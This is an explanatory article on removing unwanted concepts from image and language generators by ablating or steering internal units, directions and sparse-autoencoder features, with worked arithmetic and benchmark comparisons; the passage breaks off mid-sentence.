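# Editing what generative models produce by changing their internal units, and its use for content safety

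## What there is to change inside a generator

Concept erasure means changing a generative model so that it no longer produces a chosen concept, such as a cartoon character, an artist's style or nudity. A generative model, or generator, is a program trained on a very large collection of examples to produce images, video or text. Its developers don't write rules for drawing a tree or a face. They adjust a large network of simple arithmetic operations until its outputs resemble the examples, so the finished network can also reproduce content they would rather have left out. Wu, Lu and colleagues argue in *RASteer* (2026) that retraining on cleaner data is too expensive and that users easily get round filters on prompts or finished images. The alternative is to find and change the numbers inside the network that the unwanted content depends on.

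A generator is a sequence of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies it by a table of stored numbers called weights, usually applies a simple rule such as replacing negative results with zero, and passes the new list to the next layer. The multiplication is written Wz, where W is the weights and z is the input. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every prompt. The lists passed between layers, called activations, exist only while the model runs and differ from one input to the next. Stable Diffusion, an image generator used in most of this research, has about 860 million weights in its main network and another 123 million in the part that processes the prompt, according to the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026).

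### GANs, diffusion models and language models

The generator in a generative adversarial network (GAN) makes an image in one pass from a list of random numbers. During training, a second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the generator's images from real ones, while the generator learns to make images that the discriminator mistakes for real. *A Survey on Leveraging Pre-trained Generative Adversarial Networks for Image Editing* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2022) describes the end point as a balance at which the discriminator can no longer distinguish the two. Each layer of the generator outputs an activation, a stack of small grids called channels, each laid out like a low-resolution map of the image. *GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018), an early study of edits to such channels, splits the generator in two at one layer. The first half computes an activation r from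 the random numbers, and the second half computes the image from r alone. Everything visible in the image must therefore be present in r in some form, and changing r is enough to change the image.

A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes some of it at each of many steps. In training, developers add noise to real images and adjust the network until it can predict the noise they added. To make a new image, they run the same network over and over, anywhere from 25 to 1,000 times in the systems that Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues describe in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021). That paper is the basis of Stable Diffusion, and it made two changes that matter here. The denoising happens on a compressed version of the image, which a separate decoder turns into pixels at the end. And the prompt enters through cross-attention. A text encoder first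 turns the prompt into a list of vectors, roughly one per word. At a cross-attention layer, each patch of the image yields a query vector, and each word yields a key vector and a value vector. The layer computes

softmax(QKᵀ/√d) · V,

where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values and d is the length of a key. In words: it compares a patch's query with every key, converts the matches into shares that add up to one, and mixes the values in those proportions. A patch in which a dog is taking shape might draw mostly on the value for "dog". Gaintseva, Oncescu and colleagues (2025), in *CASteer*, edit the outputs of these layers because text from the prompt enters the image network nowhere else. With N cross-attention layers and T denoising steps, that makes N × T points at which an edit can act, each covering every patch of the image.

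A transformer language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It first turns each token into a vector. Each layer then computes something from the vector and adds the result to it, so the vector is a running total of the layers' contributions. The Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of online articles on the inner workings of these models, calls this total the residual stream and describes two kinds of layer that add to it. Attention layers bring in information from other tokens, and MLP layers process each token's vector on its own. After the last layer, the model converts the total into probabilities for the next token. Because layers only add to the total, a vector that a researcher inserts halfway through becomes part of it, and the later layers use it along with the rest. The attention layers of a diffusion model also add to a residual stream, which is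 one reason similar edits work on both images and text.

### Units and directions

A unit is one component of an activation, such as a channel in an image network or a neuron in a language model. Suppose a layer has only three units and some input produces the activation a = (4, 2, 1). Ablating the first unit means setting it to zero, so the next layer receives (0, 2, 1). If that unit is high exactly when the image contains a tree, ablating it may remove the tree and change little else.

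Often a concept has no unit to itself and appears as a pattern across several. A direction describes such a pattern. It is a fixed weighted combination of units, written as a vector, for example d = (0.6, 0.8, 0), whose length is one. The amount of a that lies along d is the dot product of the two, 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 2 + 0 × 1 = 4. Subtracting four times d from a gives (1.6, −1.2, 1), and the dot product of this new activation with d is zero. The formula is

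a′ = a − (d · a) d.

This is also ablation, but of a direction. It changes the first two units without setting either to zero and leaves the third unchanged.

Steering is the more general operation of adding or subtracting a direction while the model runs, by an amount called the strength. Subtracting d at a fixed strength of 1 turns the same activation into (3.4, 1.2, 1), leaving 3 along d where there had been 4. A fixed strength can greatly disturb an image or sentence that doesn't contain the concept. For example, the activation (4, −3, 1) has a dot product of zero with d, so ablating d leaves it unchanged, but subtracting d at a strength of 4 turns it into (1.6, −6.2, 1). Many methods therefore add a gate, a rule that uses the activation itself to determine whether and how strongly to steer. A common gate allows steering only where the dot product is positive.

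The simplest way to find a direction is to run the model on prompts with the concept and on matching prompts without it, average the activations of each group, and subtract one average from the other. Another way is to train a sparse autoencoder, a small second network, on the activations, which produces a long list of candidate directions. Either way, the edit depends on the network keeping different concepts at least partly separate, an assumption that Xie, Liu and Zhang (2025) call fundamental to the field in *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations*. The separation can only be partial because concepts also overlap in the world. For example, Liu and colleagues note that making a person's face smile and making it older can both produce wrinkles.

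### Editing the run and editing the weights

A runtime edit is an extra operation attached to the model that changes activations during generation and leaves the weights as they were. Wu and colleagues consider it an advantage that an operator can switch such edits on and off or combine them. A weight edit changes the stored numbers from W to W + ΔW. Anyone who runs the altered model gets the edit without additional code, but undoing it requires the original weights. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim and Qi, 2025) divides weight edits into fine-tuning, which trains the model further, and closed-form editing, which computes the new weights directly from a formula.

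Weight edits and steering also change activations differently. In *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering*, Meral, Oktay and colleagues (2026) write the effect of a weight edit as (W + ΔW)z = Wz + ΔWz. The added term, ΔWz, depends on z and so varies with the prompt and the position in the image, whereas fixed-strength steering adds the same vector everywhere.

Ablating a direction can be equivalent to editing the weights. Gaintseva and colleagues observe that removing a direction s of length one from the output of a layer that computes Wz gives the same result as replacing W with (I − ssᵀ)W, where I is the identity matrix. For the direction d above, I − ddᵀ has the rows (0.64, −0.48, 0), (−0.48, 0.36, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and multiplying it by (4, 2, 1) gives (1.6, −1.2, 1) as before. A developer can do the multiplication once and save the new weights, so the edit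 adds no computation at run time. This doesn't work with a gate, because "act only if positive" is not a matrix multiplication. It also doesn't work if the direction changes from one denoising step to the next, since the weights are the same at every step.

Adding a small set of constant vectors inside an image generator can reproduce most of the improvement from reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards better outputs. Meral and colleagues took generators that other teams had improved this way and fitted vectors that made each original model imitate its improved version, without changing its weights. The vectors were identical for every prompt and every part of the image, and they recovered between 90.0% and 96.3% of the improvement on six models. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the vectors amounted to 0.29 million numbers, against 18.8 million in the weight change they replaced.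 These models had learned to render text or please human raters, so the results may not apply to removing a concept. The same vector has different effects on different prompts, because later layers mix it with whatever the prompt has produced. This suggests that an edit's effect on a handful of prompts is a poor guide to its effect on others.

### Completeness and precision

Any such edit must be both complete and precise. Completeness is how thoroughly the edit removes the target concept, under both ordinary and unusual prompts. Precision is how little it changes anything else, especially the retained concepts, which it should leave alone. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) state both as inequalities in *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections*. For every prompt that calls for the target, the probability that the edited model produces an unwanted image should be at most a small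 δ. For every prompt that the edit should leave alone, the distance between the edited model's images and the original's should be at most a small ε. Either condition is trivial to meet by itself, since returning a grey rectangle for every prompt satisfies the first and leaving the model unedited satisfies the second.

Both conditions must hold for every prompt, but researchers can only test a sample. The prompts in that sample must also have produced the concept before the edit. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) uses a test prompt only if the concept appeared in all five images that the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated from it.

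The most direct measure is a detector count, in which an image classifier counts what it finds in the edited model's outputs. For nudity, the usual classifier is NudeNet, which reports exposed body parts. The usual prompts come from I2P, a set of 4,703 prompts that mostly lead to inappropriate images. Counts from different papers are hard to compare. Gaintseva and colleagues found 646 exposed parts for the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 7 with their own method, CASteer. Wu and colleagues, who ran all methods through one pipeline, found 612 for the unedited model and 24 with CASteer. For SAeUron, a method that uses a sparse autoencoder, Gaintseva and colleagues report 18, while Wu and colleagues report 372.

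The CLIP score measures how well an image matches a text. CLIP is a pair of networks, one for images and one for text, trained to give a picture and its caption similar vectors, and the score is the similarity of the two vectors. Researchers want the score to be low for the concept they are removing and high for everything else. Scores vary over a narrow range, so a modest drop can reflect a large change in the images. When Wu and colleagues removed Snoopy, the score of the images against the text fell only from 31.9 to 21.4, while the share of images that CLIP classified as Snoopy fell from 98.3% to 10.8%.

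FID, the Fréchet inception distance, compares two sets of images. An image-recognition network turns every image into a vector, and the formula compares the mean μ and the covariance Σ (the spread, and how the components vary together) of the two sets of vectors:

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½).

Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Identical sets score zero. The meaning of other values depends on the second set. If it consists of real photographs, FID measures realism. In the test by Gaintseva and colleagues, the unedited model scored 14.04 and CASteer scored 13.02, so CASteer's images were slightly more realistic by this measure. If the second set consists of the unedited model's own images, FID measures how far the edit has moved the model's output, and only this version measures precision. Wu and colleagues used it and got 17.84 for CASteer.

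LPIPS estimates how different two images look by comparing the activations they produce in a recognition network. To measure the effect of an edit, the researcher generates one image with the original model and one with the edited model, using the same prompt and starting noise. The score increases with harmless changes in composition as well as with damage.

Wu and colleagues' comparison shows why a method needs both kinds of measure. They used several methods to remove nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then generated images from ordinary photo captions and compared them with the unedited model's. The methods included SPM, a small add-on that responds to words in the prompt; UCE, a closed-form weight edit; and RASteer, their own runtime method.

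| Method | Body parts detected | FID from unedited model | LPIPS from unedited model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 612 | – | – |
| SPM | 608 | 2.57 | 0.022 |
| UCE | 130 | 72.02 | 0.618 |
| RASteer | 13 | 17.47 | 0.304 |

SPM has by far the best precision because it removed almost nothing (first column). UCE removed about four fifths of the detections and altered ordinary images the most. RASteer did better than UCE in every column, but its LPIPS of 0.304 means that pictures unrelated to nudity still changed visibly.

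### The usual test bed

Researchers still usually test these methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, which dates from 2022. Gaintseva and colleagues chose it to allow a fair comparison with earlier results. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026) reports no experiments on any other model, and *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026) says it used the model because it needs little computing power. Newer image generators such as FLUX are transformers in which image patches and words pass through the same attention layers, so they lack the separate cross-attention layers that many methods edit. According to *EraseAnything++* (2026), this difference is why older methods remove concepts only partially when researchers apply them to the newer models. In a small trial on FLUX, *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* found that UCE failed to remove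 Mickey Mouse and that ESD, another established weight edit, distorted Donald Duck, which it should have left unchanged. However, *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026) reports strong removal of objects, styles and celebrities on FLUX.

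## Removing objects from images by switching units off

Researchers first removed objects from generated images by switching off units in GANs, the dominant image generators of the late 2010s. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau and colleagues looked for units that matched an object, tested whether those units caused the object to appear, and switched them off. Developers have since moved to other kinds of generator, but many later methods follow much the same steps.

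The study used Progressive GANs, which start training on 4 × 4 pixel images and gain layers until they produce full-size images. Each generator produced only one kind of scene, such as churches or bedrooms, because it was trained only on photographs of that kind. The photographs had no object labels. Most of the experiments edited the fourth layer. Its activation has 512 channels, each an 8 × 8 grid, so one number in a grid corresponds roughly to a 32 × 32 pixel patch of the final 256 × 256 image.

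### Matching units to objects

The first step compares each unit's grid with the objects in the image. Bau and colleagues ran generated images through a segmentation network, a separate model that labels every pixel with a class such as "tree" or "sofa". They enlarged each unit's grid to the size of the image and marked the pixels where it exceeded a threshold. The score for a unit and an object is their intersection over union:

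IoU = E|M ∩ S| / E|M ∪ S|.

M is the set of pixels that the unit marks, S is the set that the segmentation network labels as the object, and E is the average over many images. If a unit marks 100 pixels, a table covers 80, and 45 are in both sets, the IoU is 45/135, or 0.33. For each pair of unit and object, the researchers chose the threshold at which the marks gave the most information about the labels.

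One unit in a dining-room generator scored 0.34 for tables, even though the tables differed in colour, material, shape and viewpoint. That is high for this study, which counted some units as matches at anything above 0.05. In the same layer, 31 of the 512 units matched tables or parts of them. In a living-room generator, 65 of 512 units matched sofas. Most units that matched objects were in the middle layers. Almost none in the first layer did, and from the tenth layer onwards units mostly matched materials, edges and colours.

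Bau and colleagues also asked crowd workers to describe what each of the 512 units in one layer of a living-room generator responded to. For 201 units, at least half of the workers gave the same word. The automatic procedure found a confident label for 154 of these, and most raters accepted 149 of the labels. It found no confident label for a unit that responded to white bars at the top and bottom of the image, because the segmentation network had no class for them. Finding the units behind an unwanted concept this way therefore requires a segmentation network that can already recognise the concept.

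### Testing whether the units cause the object

A unit that is active wherever there is a tree doesn't necessarily produce the tree. To find out, the researchers forced sets of units off and on and compared the resulting images. Let f be the second half of the generator, which turns an activation into an image, and let r′ be the part of the activation that they left alone. The two images are

x_off = f(0, r′) and x_on = f(k, r′).

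The first is the result of ablation. The second is the result of insertion, which sets the units to fixed values k, their average activations in places where the object is present. The difference between the two is the average causal effect:

ACE = E[s(x_on)] − E[s(x_off)],

where s is the share of pixels that the segmentation network labels as the object, and E averages over images and positions. If trees cover 30% of the pixels with the units on and 5% with them off, the effect is 0.25. Bau and colleagues then divided by the object's usual share of the pixels, so that they could compare rare objects with common ones.

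A set of units can score well on this measure if turning it on adds many trees, even if turning it off removes few. Only the second term matters for removing a concept, so the number of pixels that disappear after ablation is more useful.

Most objects depend on several units, and there are more than 10³⁵ ways to choose 20 units out of 512. Instead of testing sets one by one, Bau and colleagues gave every unit a number α between 0 and 1 that sets how strongly to intervene on it. Under partial ablation a unit keeps a fraction 1 − α of its activation, and under partial insertion it moves a fraction α of the way towards k. Since α can vary smoothly, the researchers could improve all 512 values together in small steps, much as developers train a network. The quantity to minimise was

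−ACE(α) + λ‖α‖,

where the second term penalises large values of α and so favours a small set of units, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The search started from the units' IoU scores. For a rare object such as a door, most positions in an image are uninformative, so half of the sampled positions already contained the object and the other half were places where switching on all the units would create it. At the end, the researchers kept the 20 units with the highest α. They then ablated the same 20 in every image.

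### What disappears and what takes its place

In a generator of conference-room images, switching off 20 units removed most of the people. Switching off a different 20 removed most of the curtains, and another 20 most of the windows. Doing the same for tables and chairs made them smaller and sparser but rarely removed them. The results also depended on the type of scene, as windows were as hard to remove from bedrooms as tables and chairs were from conference rooms.

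Bau and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the difficulty reflects the "level of choice" a generator has learned for an object. A conference room always has chairs, and modern building codes require windows in bedrooms, so the generator may never have learned to produce either room without them. Another possible explanation is that some objects depend on more than 20 units. In the living-room generator, for example, ablating 20 of the 65 sofa units would leave 45 in place. If chairs in conference rooms also depend on more than 20 units, ablating a larger set should remove them and still leave a plausible room.

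A follow-up by Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, provides some evidence of such redundancy. They found a unit in a kitchen generator whose peak activation predicted with 78.2% accuracy whether an image would contain a large window. But the generator often produced large windows while this unit was inactive, so other units could probably produce them too.

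The follow-up also measured removal on a larger sample. The researchers ranked the units of a church generator by their IoU for trees, without the search over α, and ablated the top 20. Across 10,000 images, this reduced tree pixels by 53.3%. The images were about as realistic as before and the buildings stayed the same, so the edit was fairly precise, but almost half of the tree pixels remained. A content-safety control with the same result would let through much of what it was meant to block.

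The edited images showed a building's walls and windows where a tree had stood in front of it. Bau and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the generator had already computed the hidden part of the building. The images alone can't rule out that later layers filled the gap only after the tree units were set to zero. Either way, switching units off doesn't control what replaces the removed object. In the 2018 experiments, similar-looking paintings replaced some windows, and a count of window pixels would score that as a success, the same as a bare wall. The difference could matter for content safety, because the replacement might also be unwanted.

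The count can also be wrong if the edit damages the image. Bau and colleagues found that the segmentation network mislabelled parts of distorted bedrooms from an older GAN as sky, ground and buildings. A fall in the number of detected objects is therefore convincing evidence of removal only if the edited images still look realistic.

### Why a door can't appear in the sky

Switching units on can insert objects, and failed insertions show how much an edit depends on later layers. In a church generator, Bau and colleagues switched on 20 door units at a single position in the fourth layer. If that position was on a building, a door could appear. Its size, orientation, material and style suited the building, although the inserted values were identical each time. Positions with an existing window worked particularly well. In the sky or on a tree, the same values produced no door. The 2020 follow-up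 repeated the test at every position in 10,000 images and found the same pattern.

Bau and colleagues measured how much trying to insert a door changed each later layer, relative to the usual size of that layer's activations. The change was small in the fourth layer and peaked in the twelfth. By the fourteenth, it was larger around buildings than around trees or sky. The later layers combined the same inserted values with the surrounding activations and produced a door in one place but not in another. The researchers could not explain how these layers suppress a door.

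An edit in the middle of a network therefore doesn't determine the result by itself. A researcher can confirm that a unit is at zero in the fourth layer, but still has to check the finished image to see whether the object is gone. The trace covered only insertions. If later layers can also restore an object that fits its surroundings, ablations would sometimes fail too. This might be another reason why windows are so hard to remove from bedrooms.

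Bau and colleagues used the same sets of units in GANpaint, one of the first image-editing tools to let users change a GAN's units directly. Each button, such as "door" or "brick", corresponds to 20 units. Painting switches those units on beneath the brush, and erasing sets them to zero. An edit can therefore change the units in only one part of an image. Painting a door onto the sky usually has no effect.

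### Switching off faulty units

The same approach can remove visual faults, known as artifacts, that have no object class. For each of 512 units, Bau and colleagues looked at the ten images, out of 1,000, that activated it most strongly, and noted the units whose images had obvious faults. They found 20 such units in about ten minutes and switched them all off.

The edited images were considerably more realistic. FID, which here measures distance from real photographs, fell from 43.16 to 27.14, whereas ablating 20 random units left it at 43.17. In a comparison of 1,000 images, people judged the repaired version more realistic than the original 72.4% of the time, compared with 49.9%, about chance, when random units were ablated. The improvement therefore came from the choice of units. However, the researchers measured FID on 10,000 images that strongly activated the faulty units. These were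 some of the generator's worst images, so the improvement across all its output was probably smaller.

Finding the units automatically was less reliable. Bau and colleagues generated 200,000 images and, for each unit, computed the FID of the 10,000 images that activated it most strongly. Only 10 of the 20 units with the worst scores were among the 20 they had picked by eye.

Tousi, Jeong and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Correction of Internal Units in Generative Neural Networks*, examined why such repairs sometimes fail. They found a unit with one of the worst FID scores whose images looked natural, so ablating it risked removing something harmless. To choose units another way, they labelled 2,000 generated images as normal or faulty and trained a classifier on them. They then used GradCAM to find which regions of an image had led the classifier to call it faulty. A unit's defect score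 was the average IoU between its map and those regions.

Ablating the 20 units with the highest defect scores left some faults. In one image of a church, errors in the wall texture remained because the 20 did not include all the units responsible. The researchers removed these errors by ablating 15 units they chose by hand for that fault. Adding more units to the automatic list removed more faults but also damaged the trees and the building, and FID rose steeply.

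Their solution was to reduce activations without setting them to zero, and to do so in several successive layers. For each selected unit, the new activation is

h′ = λ(1 − D)h,

where h is the original activation, D is the defect score on a scale from 0 to 1, and λ is a constant, which they set to 0.9. The units most closely associated with faults lose the most. They applied this to a fifth of the units in each layer, as far as the sixth. The table gives the FID from real photographs for 1,000 faulty images of each kind, before and after correction, with normal images for comparison.

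| Images | Churches | Faces | Bedrooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty, uncorrected | 46.95 | 36.16 | 61.17 |
| Random units ablated | 53.43 | 42.10 | 67.46 |
| Units ablated by FID score | 40.66 | 44.37 | 48.48 |
| Units ablated by defect score | 32.82 | 35.40 | 44.93 |
| Softer correction in several layers | 23.96 | 34.71 | 40.71 |
| Normal, uncorrected | 22.37 | 29.80 | 29.15 |

The softer correction brought faulty church images almost to the level of normal ones but improved faces only slightly. Ablating units by FID score made the faces worse. However, human raters reclassified only 54.5% of the corrected churches as normal, along with 53.0% of the faces and 46.8% of the bedrooms.

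The correction also had side effects. It removed glasses and sunglasses from some faces even though the fault was in the background, and Tousi and colleagues suspect that their classifier had learned to associate glasses with the fault. In another case, it changed the angle of the face and added blond hair. An aggregate score such as FID can improve even when individual images lose features that the edit should have kept.

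### Single style channels and rewritten rules

Later GANs offered finer controls. StyleGAN2's generator computes a number for each channel, called a style parameter, that scales the channel's contribution. Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020), in *StyleSpace Analysis*, changed these parameters one at a time. In a generator of faces, 1,871 of the 6,048 channels they tested (30.9%) acted mainly on one region, such as the hair or the mouth. The proportion was lower in generators of cars (15.3%) and bedrooms (7.8%).

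To find the channel for a particular attribute, such as grey hair, researchers took the style parameters of faces that had it and looked for channels whose values differed consistently from those of the average face. Between 10 and 30 examples were usually enough. For 16 of 26 attributes, they found at least one channel that controlled the attribute by itself. For the other ten, including "young" and "chubby", every channel involved also changed other things.

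The study also introduced attribute dependency, a measure of side effects. The researchers edited a face until a classifier's score for the target attribute rose by a set amount, then used other classifiers to measure how much the remaining attributes had changed. For gender, grey hair and lipstick, editing a single channel changed the other attributes less than two earlier methods that shift many channels together, however large the change to the target. With the earlier methods, making hair grey could also add wrinkles.

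Bau, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, changed the weights of one layer instead of its activations. They treated the layer as a memory. At each position it receives a vector k, which they call a key (unrelated to the keys of cross-attention), and returns a value v = Wk, which determines the shapes in a small patch of the image. To make the layer return a new value for one chosen key k*, they used the update

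W₁ = W₀ + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ.

C records how the components of the keys vary together across many images, and Λ is a vector fitted to produce the new value. For any other key k, the output changes by Λ times the number k*ᵀC⁻¹k. That number is close to zero for keys that have little in common with k*, so the rest of the image should change little.

The researchers compared this weight edit with ablation, which switches units off, on a StyleGAN2 generator of churches that sometimes reproduced watermarks from its training photographs. Among 1,000 unedited images, 64 had a visible watermark in the middle and 26 had one at the bottom. They marked the watermarks in ten images and found the 60 units that corresponded to them most closely. Ablating 30 of these units removed every watermark in the middle but left 6 at the bottom. Ablating all 60 still left 4 and distorted the rest of the image. The weight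 edit removed every watermark and changed little else. Its target was an image from which ablation had removed the watermark, and the edit extended that removal to the cases ablation had missed.

The method could also replace one object with another. When Bau and colleagues used it to turn church domes into pointed spires, 92% of the dome pixels changed as intended, and the LPIPS outside the domes was only 0.02. Retraining all the weights changed 41% of the dome pixels and produced an LPIPS of 0.36. When the method was used to turn domes into trees, it changed only 49% of the dome pixels. Specifying an edit also took much longer than pressing a button in GANpaint, since a user had to copy an object, paste it into an image and mark similar places in other images. However, the edit then applied to every image the generator produced.

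### The generators that replaced GANs

According to *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), GAN training was unstable, and developers struggled to extend GANs beyond carefully selected images of one kind of subject. GANs were also prone to mode collapse, in which a generator produces only a narrow range of images. Diffusion models avoided many of these problems. In *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, Dhariwal and Nichol (2021) reported an FID of 4.59 on 256 × 256 images from ImageNet, a large and varied collection of photographs. Their model matched BigGAN-deep, a leading GAN, with as few as 25 passes through the network per image, and it covered more of the variety in the photographs. It took more computing time than a GAN, which needs only one pass.

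*Image Generation Models* (2026) reports that many of the best systems now use rectified flow or flow matching, which need fewer steps than earlier diffusion models and often run on a transformer. In other recent systems, one model plans the image as a sequence of tokens, as a language model would, and a diffusion or flow model then produces the pixels.

The arrival of prompts mattered at least as much for concept removal as the new training methods did. Bau and colleagues' church generator took no prompts, so the ablation only had to remove the trees that random inputs produced, and the researchers could estimate its success by sampling more images. A user of a text-to-image model can ask for the target by name, describe it in other words or search for a prompt that gets round the edit. The edit also has to work across many denoising steps and leave thousands of other concepts unchanged.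 Under these conditions, it is less clear that single units are the right thing to change, and side effects are harder to measure.

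## Choosing between neurons, directions and learned features

Anyone editing a generator must first choose whether to change neurons, directions or learned features. Neurons already exist in the network, but directions must be computed, and learned features require training a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Most recent research on language models uses directions or features, but in 2026 several groups argued for going back to neurons.

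### Why single neurons fell out of favour

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to seemingly unrelated things. The most famous example, according to Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, is a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Two studies from 2023 suggested that such neurons were typical of language models too. In a small model from the AI company Anthropic, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. At OpenAI, a project that Cammarata had started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

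The leading explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) set out in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. It assumes that networks represent concepts as directions, and proposes that they fit in more concepts than they have units by using directions that are almost, but not exactly, at right angles. For example, suppose a layer has only two units but has to represent dogs, cars and trees. It could use these three directions, each of length one:

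dog = (1, 0), car = (−0.6, 0.8), tree = (−0.6, −0.8).

A car at intensity 5 produces the activation (−3, 4). The dot product of this activation with each direction is −3 for dog, 5 for car and −1.4 for tree. If later layers ignore negative values, they detect only the car. This works as long as the concepts rarely occur together. A dog and a car, both at intensity 5, produce (2, 4), and the dot products for dog and car are then only 2 each. Real layers have hundreds or thousands of units, which leaves room for many more directions with much less interference.

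The example also shows the problem with editing single units. The second unit is highest when there is a car, so a researcher who wants to remove cars might ablate it. That turns the car's activation into (−3, 0). But a tree at intensity 5 produces (−3, −4), which the edit also turns into (−3, 0), so the later layers receive the same input for both.

Polysemantic neurons don't prove that a network uses superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that concepts can lie at right angles without lining up with the units. Two concepts along (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6) each affect both units, but ablating one direction leaves the other unchanged. Under superposition, even the correct direction overlaps with others. In the three-concept example, ablating the car direction removes the car completely and lowers the tree reading only from 5 to 4.6, but it lowers the dog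 reading from 5 to 3.2.

### Directions from average activations

The simplest direction is the difference between two averages, taken at one layer over matching prompts:

v = mean(activations with the concept) − mean(activations without it).

Dividing v by its length gives a direction of length one. In the example, suppose the prompts without a car show a dog, (5, 0), and a tree, (−3, −4), which average (1, −2). Adding a car to each gives (2, 4) and (−6, 0), which average (−2, 2). The difference is (−3, 4), and dividing by its length of 5 gives (−0.6, 0.8), exactly the car direction.

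The result depends on how closely the two sets of prompts match in everything except the concept. If the only pair of prompts had been "a dog" and "a dog, a car and a tree", the difference would have been (−6, 0), an equal mixture of car and tree. The mistake would not be visible from the vector alone. Real prompts carry many such associations; for example, pictures of cars usually contain roads. A single direction may also be too simple to describe the concept. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that models represent some concepts as directions and others as curved or multi-dimensional shapes.

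Despite these problems, the method takes little compute and works at any layer. The researcher has to know the target in advance, but this is not an obstacle for a developer who has already decided to remove nudity or a cartoon character.

### Features from a sparse autoencoder

Training an SAE requires no labels or matched prompts. The researcher records a large number of activations from one layer and trains a second network to rebuild each of them as a sum of a few directions from a long list. In the version that Templeton and colleagues applied to Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic language model, the first part, the encoder, computes an activation for every feature i:

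fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ).

Here x is the activation from the language model, training sets wᵢ and bᵢ, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The second part, the decoder, rebuilds the activation as

x̂ = c + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ,

where dᵢ is the direction of feature i and c is a constant vector. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which increases with the total activation of the features and so pushes most of them to zero. The number λ sets the balance between the two.

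Suppose an SAE has learned the dog, car and tree directions and uses them in both its encoder and its decoder, with bᵢ and c set to zero. For the car's activation (−3, 4), the encoder computes 0 for dog, 5 for car and 0 for tree, and the decoder returns 5 × (−0.6, 0.8) = (−3, 4), with no error. To remove the car, the editor subtracts 5 times the car direction. On a picture of a dog or a tree, the ReLU sets the car feature to zero, so the same edit changes nothing, unlike plain ablation of the car direction. Reconstruction is worse when concepts appear together. For a dog and a car, the activation is (2, 4), the encoder computes 2, 2 and 0, and the decoder returns only (0.8, 1.6).

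Real SAEs are much larger. Templeton and colleagues trained three, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on any one token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations. About 65% of the largest SAE's features were never active in a sample of ten million tokens. One of the active features responded most strongly to the Golden Gate Bridge and weakly to similar bridges and other landmarks.

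The part of an activation that an SAE fails to reconstruct can matter a great deal. Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that replacing one layer's activations with an SAE's reconstruction usually made a language model predict text about as badly as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Subtracting only the chosen feature's contribution from the original activation can avoid most of this damage.

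A learned feature may not match exactly one concept. *SAEmnesia* (2025) describes concepts in image generators that are spread across several features, so removing one concept means changing all of those features. *Where Concept Erasure Should Occur* (2026) reports the reverse problem in video generators, where features that respond to the concept being removed often support other content too.

Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, tested whether SAE features allow more precise edits than the components of a language model's own activations. Using several sets of text categories, such as parts of speech and news topics, they suppressed one category at a time and scored each edit by how much more it lowered accuracy on that category than on the others. When they set the most relevant units to zero, the SAE did better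 in only 19 of 40 comparisons, no more than chance. When they instead reduced each unit according to the probability that its current activation came from the target category, the SAE did better in 38 of 40. The SAE therefore helped only when the edit took account of how strongly a feature was active. Haider (2026), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, found a similar benefit without an SAE. Editing only part of a neuron's activation range damaged other concepts less than switching the neuron off.

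### The case for going back to neurons

Fereidouni and colleagues used components of the residual stream, the vector that passes from layer to layer, in their comparison. The 2026 studies use "neuron" more strictly, to mean a number inside an MLP layer. The layer multiplies the token's vector by one table of weights to get a long list of numbers, applies a non-linear rule to them, and multiplies the results by a second table to get the output that it adds to the residual stream. The neurons are the numbers that go into the second multiplication.

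This distinction mattered when Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how many units a model needs for a simple task in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They gave Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model, unfinished sentences such as "The parents", after which it should prefer "are" to "is". Using 300 pairs of sentences, they ranked the units by their estimated effect on that preference. On 40 new pairs, they held all but the top-ranked units at their average activations and checked that the preference remained. They then held only the top-ranked units at their averages and checked that the preference disappeared.

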